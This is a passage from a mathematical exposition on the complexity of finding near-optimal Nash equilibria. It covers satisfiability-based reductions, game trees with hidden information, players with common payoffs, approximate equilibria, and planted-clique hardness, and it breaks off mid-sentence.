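Both players mixing x₁ and x₂ evenly is an equilibrium, because no action has an expected payoff above 1 against that mix. Any satisfying assignment gives an equilibrium in the same way. Both players play each of its n true literals with probability 1/n, and each gets n − 1. Switching to a variable yields 0 against one of these literals and n against the rest, which averages n − 1. Switching to a clause yields at most n − 1 on average, because the clause contains at least one of these literals.

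If the players instead mixed x₁ and "not x₂", the second clause would be false, and a player who chose that clause would get 2 every time. Both players would switch to it, so this mix isn't an equilibrium.

Both players choosing f is also an equilibrium, since any other strategy pays 0 against f. To show that there are no further equilibria, we can go through the other possibilities:

- If one player always plays f, the other must do so too.
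- Suppose neither player always plays f. When neither is playing f, their payoffs add up to at most 2n − 2, and to at most 2n − 4 if either plays a variable or a clause. If they ever played variables or clauses, at least one player would average less than n − 1 in these cases and would do better by always playing f. So they use only literals and f.
- If the opponent sometimes plays f, then f is strictly better than any literal. It pays at least as much against literals and more against f. So either both players always play f, or neither ever does.
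- That leaves only literals. Suppose a player used the two literals of some variable with a total probability below 1/n. The opponent could then play that variable and get more than n − 1, which is more than literals can pay. So each player gives every variable a total probability of exactly 1/n.
- If one player sometimes played a literal and the other sometimes played its negation, both would average less than n − 1 and would switch to f. So the players agree on one literal for each variable, which gives an assignment.
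- If the assignment made a clause false, that clause would pay n, and both players would switch to it. So the assignment satisfies the formula.

If the formula is satisfiable, the best equilibrium therefore has a total payoff of 2n − 2. If it isn't, the only equilibrium is (f, f), with a total of 2ε.

### Why even a rough approximation is hard

We can make ε as small as we like, because a tiny number takes only a few digits to write down. Suppose a formula has 10 variables and ε is one millionth. The best total is then 18 if the formula is satisfiable and 0.000002 if it isn't. An algorithm that always found an equilibrium with at least a millionth of the best total would have to reach at least 0.000018 when the formula is satisfiable. Only the good equilibria reach that, so we could use the algorithm to tell whether the formula is satisfiable.

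The same argument works for any other ratio, even one that gets worse as the game grows. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best total, however small. Estimating the best total without finding an equilibrium is equally hard. The result also holds for the other three objectives, because both players get the same payoff in every equilibrium of this game.

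Approximation ratios only make sense if payoffs can't be negative. Suppose an algorithm guaranteed at least 1% of the best total in every game, including those with negative payoffs. If it returned an equilibrium with a total of t when a better one exists, we could subtract t/2 from every payoff. This doesn't change the equilibria, but the returned one now has a total of 0, while the best total is positive. The algorithm would therefore have to return a better equilibrium for the new game, and repeating this would keep improving the result until it was optimal. Conitzer and Sandholm's payoffs avoid this problem because none is negative if n is at least 4, and satisfiability is still NP-hard with that restriction.

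Gilboa and Zemel's game doesn't lead to a comparable result. To make all of its payoffs non-negative, we have to add M = nk² to each. With 100 points and k = 10, each player then gets 10,000 in an equilibrium where both guess, and 10,001.0001 in one based on a clique. An algorithm that returned the worse equilibrium would still be within about 0.01% of the best. Conitzer and Sandholm's game from 2003 has a similar problem, because its lowest payoff is 2 − n. Once we add n − 2 to every payoff, each player gets n − 1 in the good equilibria and n − 2 in the bad one.

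The 2008 game is artificial, with almost nothing between its best and worst equilibria. But a milder version of the same result holds for online advertising auctions in which software bids on behalf of advertisers. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) proves that, for any fixed fraction above one half, it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium with at least that fraction of the best equilibrium's welfare. Even deciding whether some equilibrium is slightly better than the worst one is NP-hard.

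All these results are about exact equilibria. They leave open whether the problem is easier for approximate equilibria, in which players can still gain a little by deviating.

### What else the satisfiability game shows

Because all the equilibria of this game are known, Conitzer and Sandholm could use it to prove that many other questions are hard:

| Question about a bimatrix game | Answer for the satisfiability game |
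|---|---|
| Is there a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning that no outcome would be better for one player without being worse for the other? | yes if and only if the formula is satisfiable |
| Is there more than one equilibrium? | yes if and only if the formula is satisfiable |
| Is there an equilibrium that the players couldn't both improve on by deviating together? | yes if and only if the formula is satisfiable |
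| Is there an equilibrium in which Player 1 never plays f? | yes if and only if the formula is satisfiable |
| Is there an equilibrium in which Player 1 sometimes plays the literal x₁? | yes if and only if some satisfying assignment makes x₁ true |
| How many equilibria are there? | one more than the number of satisfying assignments |

The first five questions are NP-complete, even for symmetric games. The question about x₁ also matters when any equilibrium will do. Several algorithms guess which strategies the players use, and they would be faster if they could quickly rule out strategies that appear in no equilibrium, but in general they can't.

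Counting equilibria is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. In some games, equilibria form continuous sets, so there are infinitely many. Counting these connected sets is also #P-hard, because every equilibrium of the satisfiability game is isolated and so counts as one connected set. A formula with a single satisfying assignment gives a game with two equilibria. Games without ties have an odd number of equilibria, but this game has many ties. Against a satisfying assignment, f and all the variables give the same payoff as the true literals.

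The number of strategies in use is also hard to approximate, because each player uses n strategies in the good equilibria but only one in (f, f).

### Checking a guess with a linear program

For two players, these problems are no harder than NP-complete, because a list of the strategies that each player uses is a short proof that a good equilibrium exists. Suppose Player 1 uses only rows from a set I and Player 2 uses only columns from a set J. To find the best equilibrium of this kind, an algorithm can solve the following linear program:

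maximise v₁ + v₂, subject to

- (Ay)ᵢ = v₁ for every row i in I, and (Ay)ᵢ ≤ v₁ for every other row;
- (Bᵀx)ⱼ = v₂ for every column j in J, and (Bᵀx)ⱼ ≤ v₂ for every other column;
- the entries of x and of y are non-negative and add up to 1, with x zero outside I and y zero outside J.

Player 1 gets v₁ from every row they use, and Player 2 gets v₂ from every column they use, so the total payoff is v₁ + v₂. This is linear in the unknowns, whereas the formula xᵀAy + xᵀBy contains products of unknown probabilities. In the network of three points, guessing that both players use only points 1 and 2 gives the equations 7/6 · y₁ + y₂ = v₁ and y₁ + 7/6 · y₂ = v₁. These equations and y₁ + y₂ = 1 give probabilities of 1/2 and a payoff of 13/12.

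If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the region its constraints define. The coordinates of the corners are fractions whose length is polynomial in the length of the input, so some best equilibrium always has probabilities short enough to write down.

Trying all guesses takes roughly 4ᴺ linear programs if each player has N strategies. A much faster method is unlikely. Stearns and Hunt conjectured in 1990 that no algorithm can solve satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−δ)), for any fixed δ > 0. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that this Satisfiability Hypothesis is consistent with the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and can replace the refuted hypothesis in many proofs. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, Conitzer and Sandholm's game has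 only 3n + m + 1 strategies per player. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, Brunner and colleagues' theorem, applied to this game, rules out algorithms that find the best equilibrium in time 2^(N^(1−δ)).

With three or more players, the equilibrium conditions for a guess are no longer linear, so this method fails. *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (Berthelsen and Hansen, 2020) reviews results showing that the threshold problems for the total and for the smallest payoff are then ∃R-complete. It also proves that the smallest-payoff problem stays ∃R-hard in three-player zero-sum games. The total is always 0 in those games, so every equilibrium is socially optimal, but the players' individual payoffs can still differ between equilibria.

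Berthelsen and Hansen also show that deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that is safe against joint deviations is ∃R-complete for three or more players. This corrects an earlier claim that the problem is NP-complete for any number of players. The claim relied on a fast method for checking a proposed equilibrium with rational probabilities. But with three players, there may be no such equilibrium with rational probabilities, and even one that exists might take exponentially many digits to write down.

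## Hidden information in larger trees

Every bimatrix game is also a game tree with one information set, so finding the best equilibrium of a tree with hidden information is NP-hard even without chance nodes. For two players with perfect recall, the threshold problem stays in NP, with or without chance nodes, even though the matrix of a tree can be exponentially larger than the tree. However, more kinds of games are hard in larger trees. When a tree has both hidden information and chance nodes, the problem is NP-hard even if the players have identical payoffs.

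"Equilibrium" in this section means a plain Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection rules out little here, because trees with hidden information often have few subgames.

### Why two-player trees stay in NP

In a matrix game, a list of the rows and columns that the players use is a short proof that a good equilibrium exists. This list could be exponentially long for a game tree's matrix, but the sequence form, which has one variable for each sequence of a player's own moves, leads to a shorter proof.

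*Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2023) gives an example in which Player 1 has four information sets. At A, Player 1 chooses move 1 or 2. After move 1, Player 1 may then choose between 3 and 4 at B or between 5 and 6 at C, depending on what Player 2 does. After move 2, Player 1 chooses 7, 8 or 9 at D. Player 1 therefore has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 complete plans but only ten sequences, including the empty one.

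Fix Player 2's strategy, and let g(k) be the payoff that Player 1 expects from the leaves where k was Player 1's last move, assuming that Player 1 makes all the moves that lead there. This number already includes the probability that Player 2's moves and chance allow play to get there, and it is linear in Player 2's sequence weights. Working backwards gives the most that Player 1 can expect from each information set:

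- v_B = max(g(3), g(4))
- v_C = max(g(5), g(6))
- v_D = max(g(7), g(8), g(9))
- v_A = max(g(1) + v_B + v_C, g(2) + v_D)

The values of B and C add up because move 1 can lead to either of them. These equations aren't linear, but a list of the moves that Player 1 uses removes the maxima. If Player 1 uses moves 1, 3, 5 and 6, the conditions become:

- v_A = g(1) + v_B + v_C, and v_A ≥ g(2) + v_D
- v_B = g(3), and v_B ≥ g(4)
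- v_C = g(5) = g(6)
- v_D is at least g(7), g(8) and g(9)
- the sequences that end in 2, 4, 7, 8 or 9 have weight zero

Player 1's expected payoff is v_A. Player 2's conditions are similar and are linear in Player 1's weights. A linear program can therefore maximise the sum of the two payoffs for a given pair of lists. As in matrix games, some optimal solution consists of fractions that are short enough to write down. The two lists are a short proof that a good equilibrium exists, so the threshold problem is in NP. Chance nodes don't affect the argument, because they only multiply the payoffs at the leaves by fixed probabilities.

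Together with the hardness of matrix games, this makes the problem NP-complete for two-player trees with perfect recall, and Cheval and colleagues classify it the same way. Combining chance moves with hidden information therefore doesn't move the problem into a harder class.

### Players who want the same thing

The hard games so far depend on a conflict of interest or on players checking up on each other. In the knapsack tree, for example, Player 1 loses from every object that Player 2 wants packed. Suppose instead that each leaf gives both players the same payoff. In a matrix game, shared payoffs make the best equilibrium trivial to find. The cell with the highest payoff is an equilibrium because no deviation can improve on it, and no mixed equilibrium can have a higher average payoff.

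In 2008, Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges used a tree with common payoffs that is much harder. It starts from a logical formula made of clauses, such as "x or not y":

1. A chance node picks one of the clauses, each with equal probability.
2. Player 1 sees the clause and picks one of its literals.
3. Player 2 sees which variable the literal contains, but not the clause or whether the literal is negated. Player 2 sets the variable to true or false.
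4. Both players get 1 if this makes the literal true, and 0 otherwise.

Player 2 has one information set for each variable, so a complete plan for Player 2 assigns a truth value to every variable. Player 1's best reply is to pick a true literal whenever the clause has one. Each player's expected payoff is then the share of clauses the assignment satisfies.

A pair of plans that satisfies as many clauses as possible is an equilibrium, because a profitable deviation would raise the common payoff above its maximum. Randomising can't do better, because the expected payoff would be an average over pairs of plans. So in the best equilibrium, each player's payoff is the largest share of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. This payoff is 1 if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

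The following example has three clauses and two equilibria, one better than the other. In the first equilibrium, Player 2 sets all three variables to true. In the second, Player 2 sets x to false and the other two to true.

| Clause | Player 1's pick in the first equilibrium | Payoff | Player 1's pick in the second equilibrium | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | x | 1 | y | 1 |
| x or not y | x | 1 | not y | 0 |
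| not x or z | z | 1 | not x | 1 |

Each player expects 1 in the first equilibrium and 2/3 in the second. Player 1 can't improve on the second alone, because both literals of the middle clause are false. If Player 2 set y to false, the players would win on the middle clause but lose on the first. If Player 2 set x to true, they would lose on the last clause and gain nothing, because Player 1 never picks the literal x. Both players have to change their plans to reach the better equilibrium.

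The tree's matrix also has a best cell, but the matrix may be far too large to search. A formula with 30 variables and 100 clauses of three literals each gives a tree with 600 leaves. Player 1 has 3¹⁰⁰ plans and Player 2 has 2³⁰, so the matrix has more than 10⁵⁶ cells.

Chu and Halpern (2001), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, proved an earlier theorem about games of the same shape, in which each player moves once after an initial chance move and all players get the same payoff. It is NP-complete to decide whether some joint strategy in such a game has an expected payoff of at least r.

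With common payoffs, the problem is hard only if the tree has both chance nodes and hidden information. Without hidden information, backward induction finds the best equilibrium, because all players agree on the best move at every node and ties don't matter. Without chance nodes, the players can follow the path to the leaf with the highest payoff. With perfect recall, this path never visits the same information set twice, so it can't require two different moves at one information set.

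### How closely one can approximate the common payoff

A fairly good equilibrium of the satisfiability tree is easy to find. Suppose each clause contains three different variables. Random truth values satisfy each clause with probability 7/8, since only one of the eight combinations makes all three literals false. An algorithm can fix the variables one at a time, choosing values that keep the expected share of satisfied clauses at 7/8 or more. The players then take turns switching to a best reply. Every round that improves the payoff satisfies at least one more clause, so the process soon ends at an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of at least 7/8.

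Always finding an equilibrium with more than 7/8 of the best total, by any fixed margin, is NP-hard. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, for any fixed share above 7/8, no polynomial-time algorithm can always satisfy that share of the clauses of a satisfiable formula, unless P = NP. A polynomial-time algorithm that always found such an equilibrium would make this possible.

Other trees with common payoffs are harder to approximate. In a unique game, a chance node draws a pair of questions, and each player sees only one of them. Each player then chooses one of k answers. For each pair of questions, every answer of one player matches exactly one answer of the other, and both players get 1 if their answers match. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the best common payoff in such games is hard to estimate even very roughly, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* contains a proof of this conjecture,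 dated September 2026. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games where the players can match with probability at least 1 − ε from those where they can match with probability at most δ.

Suppose an algorithm always found an equilibrium with at least 2% of the best total. With ε = δ = 0.01, that equilibrium would give more than 0.019 per player in the first kind of game and at most 0.01 in the second, so the algorithm could tell the two kinds apart. The same argument works for any fixed percentage. Ran Raz's parallel repetition theorem from the 1990s already implied this for common-payoff trees with looser rules for which answers match. The new theorem extends the result to trees where one player's answer leaves the other only one way to win.

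### Equilibria without randomising

Hansen and colleagues give a linear-time method for listing the pure equilibrium outcomes of two-player trees without chance nodes. The method needs one change when the tree has hidden information.

A player who punishes a deviation may not know exactly which deviation has taken place, and so has to choose one move for the entire information set. Suppose Player 2 wants to keep Player 1's payoff low from an information set h onwards. The lowest payoff that a pure strategy can guarantee is

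m₁(h) = the minimum over moves c of the maximum over nodes u in h of m₁(the node reached from u by c).

At Player 1's nodes, the algorithm takes the largest m₁ among the children, as though Player 1 could see everything. This doesn't overestimate what Player 1 can get. Without chance nodes, a pure strategy of Player 2 and a best reply by Player 1 produce a single path, which Player 1 can plan in advance. With perfect recall, that path passes through each of Player 1's information sets at most once, so seeing more would not help.

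For example, suppose Player 1 can end the game with payoffs (3, 20) or continue it by choosing L or R. Player 2 sees that the game has continued but not whether Player 1 chose L or R.

| | Player 2 chooses a | Player 2 chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses L | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses R | 0, 0 | 4, 8 |

If Player 2 could see the move, Player 2 could answer L with b and R with a, leaving Player 1 with 0. Without seeing it, Player 2 must choose the same answer to both moves, so Player 1 can get 8 if Player 2 chooses a and 4 if Player 2 chooses b. Both are more than the 3 that Player 1 gets by ending the game at once, so Player 1 does not do that in any pure equilibrium. The pure equilibrium outcomes are (8, 2) and (4, 8), with totals of 10 and 12.

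In a better equilibrium, Player 2 randomises. If Player 2 would choose a with probability 1/3, Player 1 expects 8/3 from either L or R. This is less than the 3 Player 1 gets by ending the game, so Player 1 ends it, for a total of 23. Listing all pure equilibria can therefore miss the best one. In trees with hidden information but no chance nodes, finding the best pure equilibrium takes linear time, while finding the best equilibrium overall is NP-hard.

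Chance nodes make pure equilibria hard to find too, because a player who sees more can now do better. For example, if a chance node is a coin toss and Player 1 has to guess the result, any guess made without seeing the coin is right half the time, but a player who sees it can always be right. According to Hansen and colleagues, Blair and coauthors had already proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard in trees with chance nodes, even for zero-sum games with perfect recall.

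A small zero-sum game shows how a reduction from Partition can work. A chance node draws one of n items with probability proportional to its weight. Player 1 sees the item and puts it in the left or the right box. Player 2, who sees neither the item nor which box Player 1 chose, guesses the box or passes. Player 2 pays Player 1 nothing for a correct guess, 1 for a wrong guess and 1/2 for passing.

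Player 1 can guarantee 1/2 on average by tossing a coin for each item, and Player 2 can limit the average loss to 1/2 by passing, so Player 1's average payoff is exactly 1/2 in every equilibrium. In a pure equilibrium, Player 1 has a fixed box for each item. Both boxes must then have the same total weight, because otherwise Player 2 would do better by guessing the heavier one. With weights 1, 2 and 3, Player 1 can put the 3 in one box and the rest in the other, and this is an equilibrium if Player 2 passes. With weights 1, 1 and 4, Player 2 can guess the box that contains the 4 and lose at most 1/3 on average, so no pure equilibrium exists.

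The game therefore has a pure equilibrium if and only if the weights can be split evenly. Finding a randomised equilibrium requires no computation, because tossing a coin for each item and passing is always an equilibrium.

### Players who forget

Because the two players in the satisfiability tree have the same interests, we can also treat them as one player who forgets the clause between the two moves. Trees without perfect recall can be hard even with one player and no chance nodes.

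Hansen and colleagues give an example in which the only player chooses L or R three times but can't tell the three decisions apart. Three L's pay −2, three R's pay −1 and everything else pays 0. A player who commits to one move gets at best −1. A player who independently chooses L with probability p each time expects

−2p³ − (1 − p)³.

The player's expected payoff is highest at p = √2 − 1 (about 0.414), where it is about −0.34. The best strategy therefore requires an irrational probability, which is never necessary in two-player games with perfect recall.

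Their proof of NP-hardness uses forgetfulness to imitate a chance node. It starts from a formula with m = 2ᵏ clauses, each containing three variables. The player first makes 2k choices between left and right, all in the same information set. These choices form k pairs, in which "left, right" stands for the bit 0 and "right, left" for 1. If both choices in a pair are the same, the game ends with a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the k bits select a clause, and the player chooses truth values for its variables without remembering which clause it is. The payoff is 1 if these values satisfy the clause.

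If the player goes left with probability p, each bit has probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Each clause therefore comes up with probability at most 1/4ᵏ = 1/m². The player's expected payoff over all m clauses is then at most 1/m, and it reaches 1/m only if the player chooses p = 1/2 and satisfies every clause. So deciding whether the player can get an expected payoff of at least 1/m is as hard as deciding whether the formula is satisfiable.

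The best pure strategy in such a game is easy to find. For each leaf, an algorithm checks whether the player can reach it while making the same move throughout each information set. This is the reverse of the game with the boxes, where a pure equilibrium was hard to find and a randomised one was easy. With two players, forgetting can leave a game with no equilibrium if they randomise separately at each information set. Hansen and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether such an equilibrium exists in zero-sum trees with imperfect recall and no chance nodes.

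### Three or more players

With perfect recall, moving from two players to three changes the complexity class of the threshold problem. Vittorio Bilò and Marios Mavronicolas proved that the problem is ∃R-complete for three-player matrix games, so it is ∃R-hard for three-player trees with information sets. Cheval and colleagues proved that it is also in ∃R for trees with perfect recall, even if there are chance nodes and the number of players is part of the input, so it is ∃R-complete for these trees.

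The sequence form turns the problem for trees into a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, which puts the problem in ∃R. With several players, the numbers g(k) contain products of the other players' sequence weights, so the conditions for an equilibrium are polynomial instead of linear. An equation can replace the lists of moves by requiring that the weight of a sequence, multiplied by what the player would lose by making its last move, is zero. If a product contains many weights, extra variables can represent the partial products, which keeps every equation short. The tree then has a good enough equilibrium if and only if the system has a real solution.

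A solution can be much longer than the system it solves. If p₁ = 1/2 and pₖ₊₁ = pₖ², every pₖ is a probability, but after 40 squarings, writing out p₄₁ takes more than 10¹² binary digits. A proposed solution may therefore be too long to serve as a short proof, which is why ∃R may be larger than NP.

The same jump occurs for a stricter kind of equilibrium. An equilibrium is quasi-strict if each player assigns positive probability to every action that is a best reply. Every bimatrix game has a quasi-strict equilibrium, and *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2026) shows that finding one is in PPAD, just as finding a Nash equilibrium is. With three or more players, a quasi-strict equilibrium may not exist, and the paper proves that deciding whether one does is ∃R-complete.

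Until recently, researchers knew only that ∃R lies between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In autumn 2026, AI systems showed that it lies in the counting hierarchy, which is contained in PSPACE. *Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy* (February 2026) describes this hierarchy in terms of majorities. At the first level, the task is to decide whether a fast test accepts most strings of a given length. At the second, it is to decide whether, for most strings y₁, the test accepts most strings y₂, and each further level adds another majority. The paper shows that the hierarchy contains the problem of deciding whether polynomial equations have a complex solution. In June, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) still listed as open whether the hierarchy contains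 the same problem for real solutions.

OpenAI released a proof on 6 October that places ∃ℝ at level 26 of the hierarchy. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) lowers this to level 4, and ChatGPT had written almost all of its proof by 29 September. The proof combines all the constraints into one polynomial in m variables. This polynomial has 5ᵐ critical points, which are the points where all its first derivatives are zero. The constraints have a solution if and only if the polynomial is below a known threshold at some real critical point.

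To check whether such a point exists, the proof assigns a number to each critical point. At a real point, the number is negative if the point is below the threshold and passes a random test, and positive otherwise. Points that aren't real come in pairs, and the two numbers in each pair have a positive product. The product of all 5ᵐ numbers is therefore negative exactly when an odd number of real points are below the threshold and pass the test. With a suitable random test, there is a good chance that only one does. The product is too long to write down, but nested majorities can determine its sign.

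For games with three or more players, this gives a better upper limit on how hard it is to find the best equilibrium. If the threshold problem were PSPACE-hard, all of PSPACE would now collapse to level 4 of the counting hierarchy. The problem is therefore less likely to be as hard as optimising one type of correlated equilibrium in trees, which Cheval and colleagues prove is PSPACE-hard. The result doesn't provide a fast algorithm. It also doesn't show that ∃R equals NP, because the counting hierarchy contains NP and probably much more.

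Both proofs also cover statements of the form "there are real numbers such that, for all other real numbers, ...", and statements with any fixed number of such alternations. They therefore apply to questions that compare equilibria, such as whether a three-player game has an equilibrium that every player likes at least as much as any other equilibrium.

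## Settling for approximate equilibria

In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. Payoffs here lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise, which gives ε a fixed scale and makes every pair of strategies a 1-equilibrium. Accepting a small fixed ε makes near-best equilibria of bimatrix games much easier to find, though probably still not in polynomial time.

An approximate equilibrium can be far from every exact one. In the following game, defecting is always better for each player, so the only exact equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives them a total payoff of 0.2.

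| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

If both players cooperate, each could gain only 0.1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is a 0.1-equilibrium. Its total payoff is 1.8. "Near-best" can therefore mean close to the total payoff of the best exact equilibrium or close to that of the best ε-equilibrium, and the second total can be much higher.

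### A small sample is enough

Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta proved in 2003 that every bimatrix game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses about (log n)/ε² strategies, where n is the number of strategies per player. They proved this by sampling at random from an exact equilibrium.

Let (x, y) be an exact equilibrium with payoffs v₁ and v₂. Draw k rows at random according to x, and let x′ be the strategy that picks each of these k draws with probability 1/k, so a row drawn twice has probability 2/k. Draw k columns from y in the same way to get y′.

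The payoff of a row against y′ is an average of k independent draws, and its expected value is the row's payoff against y. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, the probability that the average is too high by more than ε/2 is at most e^(−ε²k/2), and the same holds for too low. There are n rows and n columns, so the probability that any of them is off by more than ε/2 in either direction is at most 4n · e^(−ε²k/2). This is less than 1 if

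k > 2 ln(4n)/ε².

So in at least one sample, all these payoffs are within ε/2 of their exact values. Player 1 uses every row in x′ in the exact equilibrium, so each of these rows gives Player 1 exactly v₁ against y and at least v₁ − ε/2 against y′. No row gives more than v₁ + ε/2 against y′, so Player 1 can gain at most ε by deviating. The same argument works for Player 2. Each player's payoff is also within ε/2 of its value in the exact equilibrium, so the total is within ε.

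An algorithm that isn't given the exact equilibrium can still try every pair of multisets, one of k rows and one of k columns (a multiset can contain the same item several times). It keeps the ε-equilibrium with the highest total. One of the pairs it tries is a good sample from the best exact equilibrium, so the result is at most ε worse than that equilibrium. There are at most n²ᵏ pairs, so this takes n^O(log n/ε²) time. For a fixed ε, this running time is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows only as fast as log n.

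The algorithm can also avoid guessing Player 1's strategy x. Once y′ is fixed, the conditions for an ε-equilibrium and the total payoff are both linear in Player 1's probabilities, so a linear program can find the best x for each y′. The table compares the number of multisets that remain for ε = 1/4 with the number of subsets of one player's strategies.

| Strategies per player | Draws k | Multisets of k strategies | Subsets |
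|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 266 | about 10²⁸¹ | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 1,000,000 | 487 | about 10¹⁸²³ | about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ |

The method is hopeless in practice for both games, but it scales far better than searching through subsets. When the number of strategies grows from a thousand to a million, the number of multisets has about six times as many digits, while the number of subsets has a thousand times as many. For small games or small ε, sampling has no advantage. With 1,000 strategies and ε = 0.1, for example, it needs 1,659 draws, and there are more multisets of that size than subsets.

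### Why exact equilibria are still hard to approximate

For any fixed fraction, it is NP-hard to find an exact equilibrium whose total payoff is at least that fraction of the best possible among exact equilibria, so even quasi-polynomial time is probably not enough. The sampling algorithm doesn't contradict this, because its output may not be an exact equilibrium.

In Conitzer and Sandholm's satisfiability game, an approximate equilibrium can have a much higher total payoff than any exact one. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the only exact equilibrium is for both players to choose the fallback strategy f, for a total close to 0. But suppose both players mix evenly over the n true literals of an assignment that makes some clause false. Each gets n − 1, and the best deviation is to choose the false clause, which pays n. Dividing all payoffs by n reduces this gain from 1 to 1/n. With 100 variables,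 any assignment therefore gives a 0.01-equilibrium with a total of 1.98, so finding one requires no knowledge of the formula, not even whether it is satisfiable.

The guarantee is also additive, which makes it weak when payoffs are small. If the best exact equilibrium has a total payoff of 0.04, an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.05 may have a total payoff of 0.

This relaxation helps less in game trees. A tree can have exponentially many plans, so even the logarithm of their number can be as large as the tree. In the satisfiability tree with common payoffs, the limit on what players can get applies to every pair of strategies, not just to equilibria. Finding a near-best ε-equilibrium of such trees is therefore NP-hard, even with a constant additive error.

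### What polynomial time can achieve

A 1/2-equilibrium is easy to find. Let i be any row, let column j be a best reply to i, and let row r be a best reply to j. Player 2 plays j, and Player 1 plays i and r with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 plays a best reply half the time, so Player 1 can gain at most 1/2 by deviating. Player 2's column is a best reply to i, which Player 1 plays half the time, so Player 2 can't gain more than 1/2 either.

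More complicated algorithms do better. Li and Li achieved the best current guarantee for two players, about 0.3095, in 2026, according to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026).

In *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium*, Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč (2013) give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a 1/2-equilibrium whose total payoff is at least that of the best exact equilibrium. They also show that for any fixed ε below 1/2, finding a near-best ε-equilibrium is as hard as finding a planted clique. So finding a near-best approximate equilibrium still seems harder than finding any approximate equilibrium.

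### Planted cliques

A planted clique is a set of k points, all connected to one another, in a graph of n points where each remaining pair is connected with probability 1/2. The task is to find those k points. With a million points, cliques that arise by chance have at most about 40 points. A slightly larger planted clique can be told apart from chance cliques, and trying all sets of about 40 points finds it in quasi-polynomial time. But the polynomial-time methods that Austrin and colleagues describe need a clique of about √n points, which is 1,000 here.

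Elad Hazan and Robert Krauthgamer first used this gap for equilibria. They showed that for some small constant ε, finding a near-best ε-equilibrium is as hard as finding a planted clique of C ln n points, for some constant C. Austrin and colleagues adapted their game to reach every ε below 1/2. In a simple version of it, each player picks a point or uses one of many extra strategies:

| | Player 2 picks j | Player 2 uses an extra column |
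|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks i | α each if i = j or the points are connected; otherwise 0 each | 0 for Player 1; 0 or 1 for Player 2 |
| Player 1 uses an extra row | 0 or 1 for Player 1; 0 for Player 2 | 0 each |

Here α is slightly more than 1/2. Each "0 or 1" is drawn at random when the game is constructed, and is 1 with a fixed probability β smaller than α.

If both players mix evenly over the planted clique, each gets α. An extra strategy gives a payoff of only about β against this mix, so neither player gains by deviating. There are so many extra rows that if Player 2 concentrated on very few points, one of the rows would give Player 1 a payoff of 1 against all of them, and Player 1 would gain about 1 − α by switching to it. So if ε is less than 1 − α, both players must spread their probability over at least some multiple of log n points.

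A near-best total also requires that most of the pairs the players pick are connected. In a random network, normally only about half of the pairs between two groups of this size are connected. If the share is at least 5/9, an algorithm can use the groups to reconstruct the clique.

This also explains why the hardness stops at 1/2. If Player 1 uses an extra row that pays 1 against Player 2's point, the payoffs are (1, 0). This is an equilibrium with an average payoff of 1/2 and doesn't require a clique. So the clique matters only if α is more than 1/2, which makes 1 − α, the gain that keeps players from concentrating, less than 1/2.

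When ε is small enough, it is hard to guarantee even a small fraction of the best total payoff. Austrin and colleagues show that for every η > 0 there is an ε for which, in games that have an equilibrium with an average payoff of at least 1 − η, finding an ε-equilibrium with an average payoff of at least η is as hard as finding planted cliques. For every ε above about 0.3095, a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the best total. This follows from combining Li and Li's algorithm with a result of Artur Czumaj, Michail Fasoulakis and Marcin Jurdziński, who proved that any polynomial-time algorithm that finds some ε-equilibrium can be turned into one that also guarantees a constant fraction of the best total, for a slightly larger ε.

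These lower bounds assume that no polynomial-time algorithm finds planted cliques of logarithmic size. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't settle whether that is true, because a quasi-polynomial algorithm is already known and the question is whether there is a polynomial one. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists no such algorithm among its results up to 7 October 2026.

### From formulas to games

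The planted clique assumption is about random networks. Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein replaced it with the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is about how hard 3-SAT is in the worst case. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) strengthened the result and extended it to ε close to 1/8. Both proofs use free games as an intermediate step.

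In a free game, a referee draws two questions independently and sends one to each player, and the players win or lose together depending on their answers. The satisfiability tree isn't a free game, because Player 2's question is always a variable from Player 1's clause. Independence matters because a matrix game has no referee, so the players have to pick their own questions, and in a Nash equilibrium they randomise independently.

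If the referee independently drew one clause and one variable, the variable would almost never appear in the clause, and the players would rarely have to agree on anything. The solution is to ask about many clauses and many variables at once:

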